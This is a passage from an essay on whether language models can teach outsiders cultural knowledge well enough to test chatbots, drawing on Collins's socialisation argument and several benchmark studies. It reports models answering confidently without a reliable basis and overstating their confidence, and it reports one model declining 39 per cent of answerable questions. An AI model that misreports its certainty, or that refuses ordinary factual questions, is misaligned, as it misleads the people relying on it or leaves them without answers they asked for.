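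Collins divides human learning into stages. At home, a child learns to speak and to tell right from wrong from a few people who use words consistently, always calling a rattle a rattle. Collins speculates that this consistency gives the child her idea of truth. School adds written language, and work or university adds specialist language. He writes that a model, by contrast, is "not born into a society, it is born into a body of text". Its training begins with written language, without the home stage, and takes in the output of every group that uses the internet, including cranks and liars.

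People on the fringes of a society are often the most active online, so the amount of text expressing an opinion is a poor guide to how many people hold it. A model's training text about one Indonesian district might include tourist guides, a comedian's sketches and insults from the next district, and a child raised there would learn early which of these to ignore.

Developers correct some of this afterwards by paying people to rank a model's answers and label offensive text, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation. He cites workers in Kenya who labelled text for OpenAI, and infers that they supplied moral judgements common to Kenya and Western countries. Such workers should catch a threat of violence that people everywhere would recognise, but they would probably miss the remark about the seat by the stove unless one of them came from the district.

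An anonymous referee told Collins that his paper was out of date before it appeared. ChatGPT had credited Collins with books he had not written, but a later version did not repeat the mistake when the referee tried it. Collins answered that one corrected example did not show that developers had solved the general problem. If they had, he wanted to know how, because the method would reveal something about socialisation.

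Collins's argument is stronger against using a model as a judge than as a teacher. People learn a great deal from encyclopaedias, which have had no upbringing either. The risk is that a learner treats a chatbot as a friend from Jakarta because it converses like one. On his account, questioning it is closer to reading about Indonesia than to talking with Indonesians.

### A fringe paper and a goat

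Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, compare language models with the gravitational-wave physicists Collins studied. Collins had sent several physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One praised its text, equations and figures, but all of them recognised it as a fringe paper and chose not to study it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and they thought the attack on relativity was long past its "sell-by date".

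Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking in small, closed groups, and that models have no access to this talk. They did not give the fringe paper to any model, so this part of their argument is untested. Some of the physicists' reasons can also be inferred from written records. For example, a model connected to a citation database could find that hardly anyone cites the journal. Collins and Thorne reply that a rule based on such statistics would also reject every radical new idea, whereas physicists know that they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein.

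Collins and Thorne tested AI systems on a modified Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show host hides a car in one of three boxes and goats in the other two. A contestant picks a box, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining box raises the contestant's chance of winning the car from one-third to two-thirds. In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave 20 systems a version in which the players were the few survivors of an apocalypse. The systems included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude and DeepSeek R1, and all 20 advised switching. Ten people who had been told the standard solution all raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have the goat.

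The contrast is striking but somewhat overstated. Fourteen people replied, but Collins and Thorne set aside four, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the standard solution. The comparison also used only one puzzle, and it is understandable for a system to read "the Monty Hall game" as a game played for a car.

Collins and Thorne expected later models to give the human answer within a year or two, because people would by then have discussed the puzzle in writing. They had seen this happen with an earlier variant in which the doors were made of glass. Their explanation is hard to refute, since they can attribute any later success to published discussion or to a developer's correction. A better test would give each generation of models new, unpublished puzzles. If the failure rate kept falling, published answers could not be the whole explanation.

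For a tester, the argument is most persuasive when applied to new expressions. When the television reporter first said "Let's go, Brandon", nobody had yet written an explanation that a model could have learned from.

### Whether newer models still fail

In June 2026 Collins, Thorne, Paul Newbury and Robert Evans published a longer list of failures, with an example of each. They trace 13 kinds of failure mainly to where models get their information. Three kinds concern reflexivity, the ability to assess one's own knowledge before making a claim. Four concern how models interact with people, and six are technical mistakes. The examples show that these failures can happen, but not how often they happen or whether the next model will repeat them.

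At least one of their complaints can be measured. According to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), the four researchers describe a "response imperative", the models' tendency to give an answer whether or not they have a reliable basis for one. People, by contrast, learn at school when to admit that they don't know.

In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 factual questions about history, beliefs, customs, expressions and cultural products. Native speakers of 11 languages wrote the questions from sources in those languages, and each question has one short answer. The models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and each model answered every question five times.

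| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Combined score in Indonesian | Combined score in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 30% | 3% | 63 | 57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 43% | 2% | 45 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 48% | 2% | 43 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40% | 22% | 39% | 61 | 11 |

The combined score runs from 0 to 100 and gives credit for right answers while penalising both wrong answers and frequent refusals to answer.

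GPT-5.5 hardly ever declined to answer, and it was wrong about two questions in five, so the complaint still applies to some recent models. But Claude Opus 4.7 declined 39 per cent of the questions and gave the fewest wrong answers of the 21 models. Because the tendency to answer regardless differs greatly between models, learning from text alone probably does not cause it.

A model's stated confidence is little help in judging its answers. Chen and colleagues found that most of the models they checked were right only 20 to 50 per cent of the time when their stated confidence was above 90 per cent. Asking the same question again can help a little, because a model with only a weak basis for an answer often gives different answers. A learner who gets three different explanations of one proverb should at least doubt all of them.

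These scores probably understate how well the models would do on everyday questions. The researchers tried draft questions on three models and sent back for review any that the models answered too easily, so the collection leans towards hard ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the answers, including its own, although it only had to check them against a known answer.

### The case that models have learned from talk

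The best argument that a model could have something like interactional expertise comes from Collins's own theory, in which fluency in a practice's language brings understanding of the practice. Models learn almost entirely from language. They now write fluent prose, although Selinger doubted that an entity with no body could become fluent in any language. Collins describes his research programme as in one sense a friend of the new AI, because both give language a large role.

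He and Thorne count emails and text messages as a continuation of conversation when the writers already know each other, which weakens the possible reply that the theory concerns spoken conversation. The difference between talk and text therefore depends partly on who is writing to whom. An online forum falls somewhere between writing to acquaintances and writing to strangers. Its members tease and correct one another for years, often without meeting. Nearly everything they say to each other is written there, so training a model on the whole forum covers most of that community's talk.

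The case for models is strongest for groups whose members interact mostly online, and weakest for a district where people make their cruellest remarks at dinner. An imitation game could test this by having a model pose as a long-standing member of a beer-reviewing forum and as a native of the stove district, with real members of each group as judges. If spoken conversation matters as much as Collins thinks, the judges should catch the model far more often in the district.

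Collins and Thorne also consider what would happen if a model could listen in on the physicists as Collins did. They are pessimistic because they think the model would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, though they admit that Collins lacks one too. But he scored nearly as well as the specialists, so lacking that apprenticeship need not stop a model from doing the same.

### Which language to ask in

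A learner who speaks some Indonesian can question a language model in Indonesian or in English. Three studies of language and cultural knowledge seem at first to give contradictory advice on which to use.

Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, wrote multiple-choice questions about 1,760 wars, leaders, national parks and monuments in nine countries. They put each question in four wordings and seven languages, for a total of 49,280 questions, and tested eight models on them. The models' skill in a language did not always match their knowledge of the country where it is spoken. They did best in English, even on questions about countries where people mostly speak another language. They answered better in German and Spanish than in Hindi, Chinese or Japanese, yet some of them knew more about India, China and Japan than about Germany or Spain.

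The design favours English, because its lists of wars and monuments came from the English Wikipedia. Most of the models were small and are now old, though GPT-4 was also tested. Knowing a prime minister's birth year is weak evidence that someone would understand a toast.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate two effects that a plain accuracy score mixes together. A model may do worse in Telugu because it handles Telugu badly, although it has picked up more about local life from Telugu text than from English. They gave about 80 models two kinds of question, some that need no local knowledge and some that do, in English and in each of 13 other languages. They then estimated each model's ability with a formula from educational testing:

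P(right answer) = σ(θ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability with one kind of question in one language, b is the difficulty of the question, and σ is a curve that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Subtracting the ability in English from the ability in the local language gives a gap for each kind of question. The gap on general questions measures skill in the language. The gap on cultural questions combines that skill with access to local knowledge, so subtracting the general gap from it should leave only the access:

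knowledge gap = gap on cultural questions − gap on general questions

In Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the least online text in the study, the average gap was −1.22 on general questions and −0.27 on cultural ones. With these gaps, a model that would get a question right 70 per cent of the time in English would get it right in Telugu or Nepali about 41 per cent of the time if it were a general question and about 64 per cent if it were a cultural one. The knowledge gap is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95 in favour of the local language.

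This gap favoured the local language in 98 per cent of model-language pairs. For most models, weak language skills hid the advantage. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had smaller language problems and answered most cultural questions better in the local language even without correction.

Translation may explain part of the result. The general questions come from an English test translated into other languages, while the cultural questions were written in the local language and translated into English. If translation makes questions harder to answer, models would do better on cultural questions in the local language even if they had no extra local knowledge in that language. Native speakers discarded poor translations of the cultural questions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The study also used only multiple-choice questions, while a learner asks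 open-ended ones.

The third study compared models' answers with surveys of opinion. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, put 864 survey questions to 26 models for 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They scored how close each answer came to the national average:

score = 1 − |model's answer − national average| ÷ length of the scale

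If people in a country average 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 2, the score is 1 − 1.2 ÷ 3 = 0.6. Asking in Arabic, Persian or Turkish instead of English lowered the score by 0.050 on average, which is an extra error of about 0.15 of a point on a four-point scale. Nearly every model did worse, including those built for Arabic.

The drop does not contradict Zhang and colleagues, because Zahraei and colleagues did not correct for weaker language skills. They say they cannot tell these apart from weaker cultural understanding. Matching a national average is also a different task from recalling a local fact. A learner can reasonably ask the strongest models in the local language, then in English, and ask a native wherever the answers disagree.

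### What an outsider who reads only English gains

Chen and colleagues also checked how many of their 913 non-English questions had answers in English sources. They found direct English evidence for 43, or 4.7 per cent. They looked only for readily available evidence, so some of the other answers may well exist in English too. Even so, the answers to most of the questions natives had thought worth asking were hard to find in English.

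Someone who relies on English books and websites would therefore miss most of this knowledge, but a model can give her some of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's combined scores ranged from 53 to 80 in the ten languages other than English. With only direct English evidence, it could hardly have got more than one question in 20 right, so it must have drawn mostly on text in other languages or on scattered English clues that the check did not count.

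Models can also pass on some of this cultural knowledge in English. In a smaller test by Chen and colleagues, the score was 21.1 with questions in the original language and 25.5 with English translations. Web search raised the original-language score to 25.9 but left the English score almost unchanged, at 25.8. In a separate comparison, search improved two models by four or five percentage points and made no difference to a third.

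The learner cannot check a model's answers. If a model gives her a wrong account of a mourning custom, she will usually find no English page that contradicts it. Nearly half of the models' wrong answers in the study misidentified a practice, belief or symbol, and such mistakes look plausible to an outsider. She could translate Indonesian pages by machine, but she would still need to know which of them Indonesians take seriously. Learning the language would let her read those pages herself and ask the people who wrote them.

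These tests all cover facts or average opinions, so they don't show whether a model can teach someone to recognize a threat in a polite phrase. For relational knowledge, the kind that someone could explain but hasn't, a model has one advantage over a friend, which is that a tester can ask it about every line of every answer. The tester who approved the toast had no reason to ask about the stove in particular. A friend would soon tire of being asked about everything, but she can ask a model how each line might offend somebody from the district.

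### Learning from the system under test

A tester who learns a culture from a chatbot and then tests that chatbot is likely to share its mistakes. Suppose that wishing someone a seat by the stove can be offensive, but the model's training text always treated the seat as a reward for hard work. The chatbot will put the phrase in a toast and, if the tester asks what it means, will explain it as a kind wish for rest. She then marks the toast as safe because her understanding of it comes from the same incomplete text.

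A model can be accurate in general and still be useless for teaching testers. For example, if a district has 1,000 expressions that can insult people and a model mistakes 300 of them for harmless ones, a tester who learns from the model will know at most the other 700. If the chatbot she tests makes the same mistakes, its unintentional insults will all come from the 300 she doesn't know, and she will catch none of them. A tester who learned only 600 expressions from a native friend, with gaps unrelated to the model's, would know about 180 of those 300.

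The problem is smaller when the model has the right information but fails to use it. Collins and Thorne cite an example in which somebody gave GPT-4o a version of the Schrödinger's cat puzzle in physics where the cat was already dead when it went into the box. GPT-4o still put the cat's chance of being alive at 50 per cent. Collins and Thorne blame the huge amount of writing about the standard puzzle, which outweighs a small change in the wording. The same model would surely have answered correctly if asked outright whether dead cats revive. Similarly, a chatbot might write the toast from habit and still explain the insult when somebody asks about that phrase.

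The problem is also smaller when a tester tricks a chatbot into writing something any model would label as harmful, such as a threat to burn down a house. Learning about a culture from the model is most dangerous when the tester is looking for faults caused by gaps in the model's knowledge of that culture, and developers look for people with cultural knowledge to find these faults.

Learning from a different model than the one being tested helps if the two have different gaps in their knowledge. Doubao 2.0 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored about 56 on Chen and colleagues' Chinese questions, compared with 11 for Claude Opus 4.7, but only 28 on their Japanese questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models from China, the United Arab Emirates and France had an extra advantage in their home languages. But developers train their models on much of the same internet text, so two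 models may agree only because both learned the same mistake.

The mistake can also feed back into the model if a developer uses the tester's verdicts to train the next version, because her approval of the toast becomes evidence that the phrase is kind. Collins fears that models will socialise people, who will take on the models' values without noticing. A team that learned Indonesian manners from a chatbot and then graded chatbots on them would be a small example.

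A native's check is independent of the model because she learned the phrase from people in the district. She will have gaps too, but they come from her class, age and family, so they are unlikely to match the model's. She need not check every explanation that the outsider got from the model. If she checks a random 50 and finds 15 wrong, the true share of wrong explanations is probably between about 19 and 44 per cent, and the developer can decide whether the model is accurate enough to teach outsiders. The sample should include answers that the model gave with great confidence, since its confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right.

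Having the native check a random sample of the answers that the outsider passed will also reveal some of the shared mistakes. She should write down her own verdict before she sees the model's explanation, because a fluent account of the stove as an honour might persuade her that her family was unusual. She also must not ask a chatbot herself. *The GaoYao Benchmark* took this precaution for one of its tasks.
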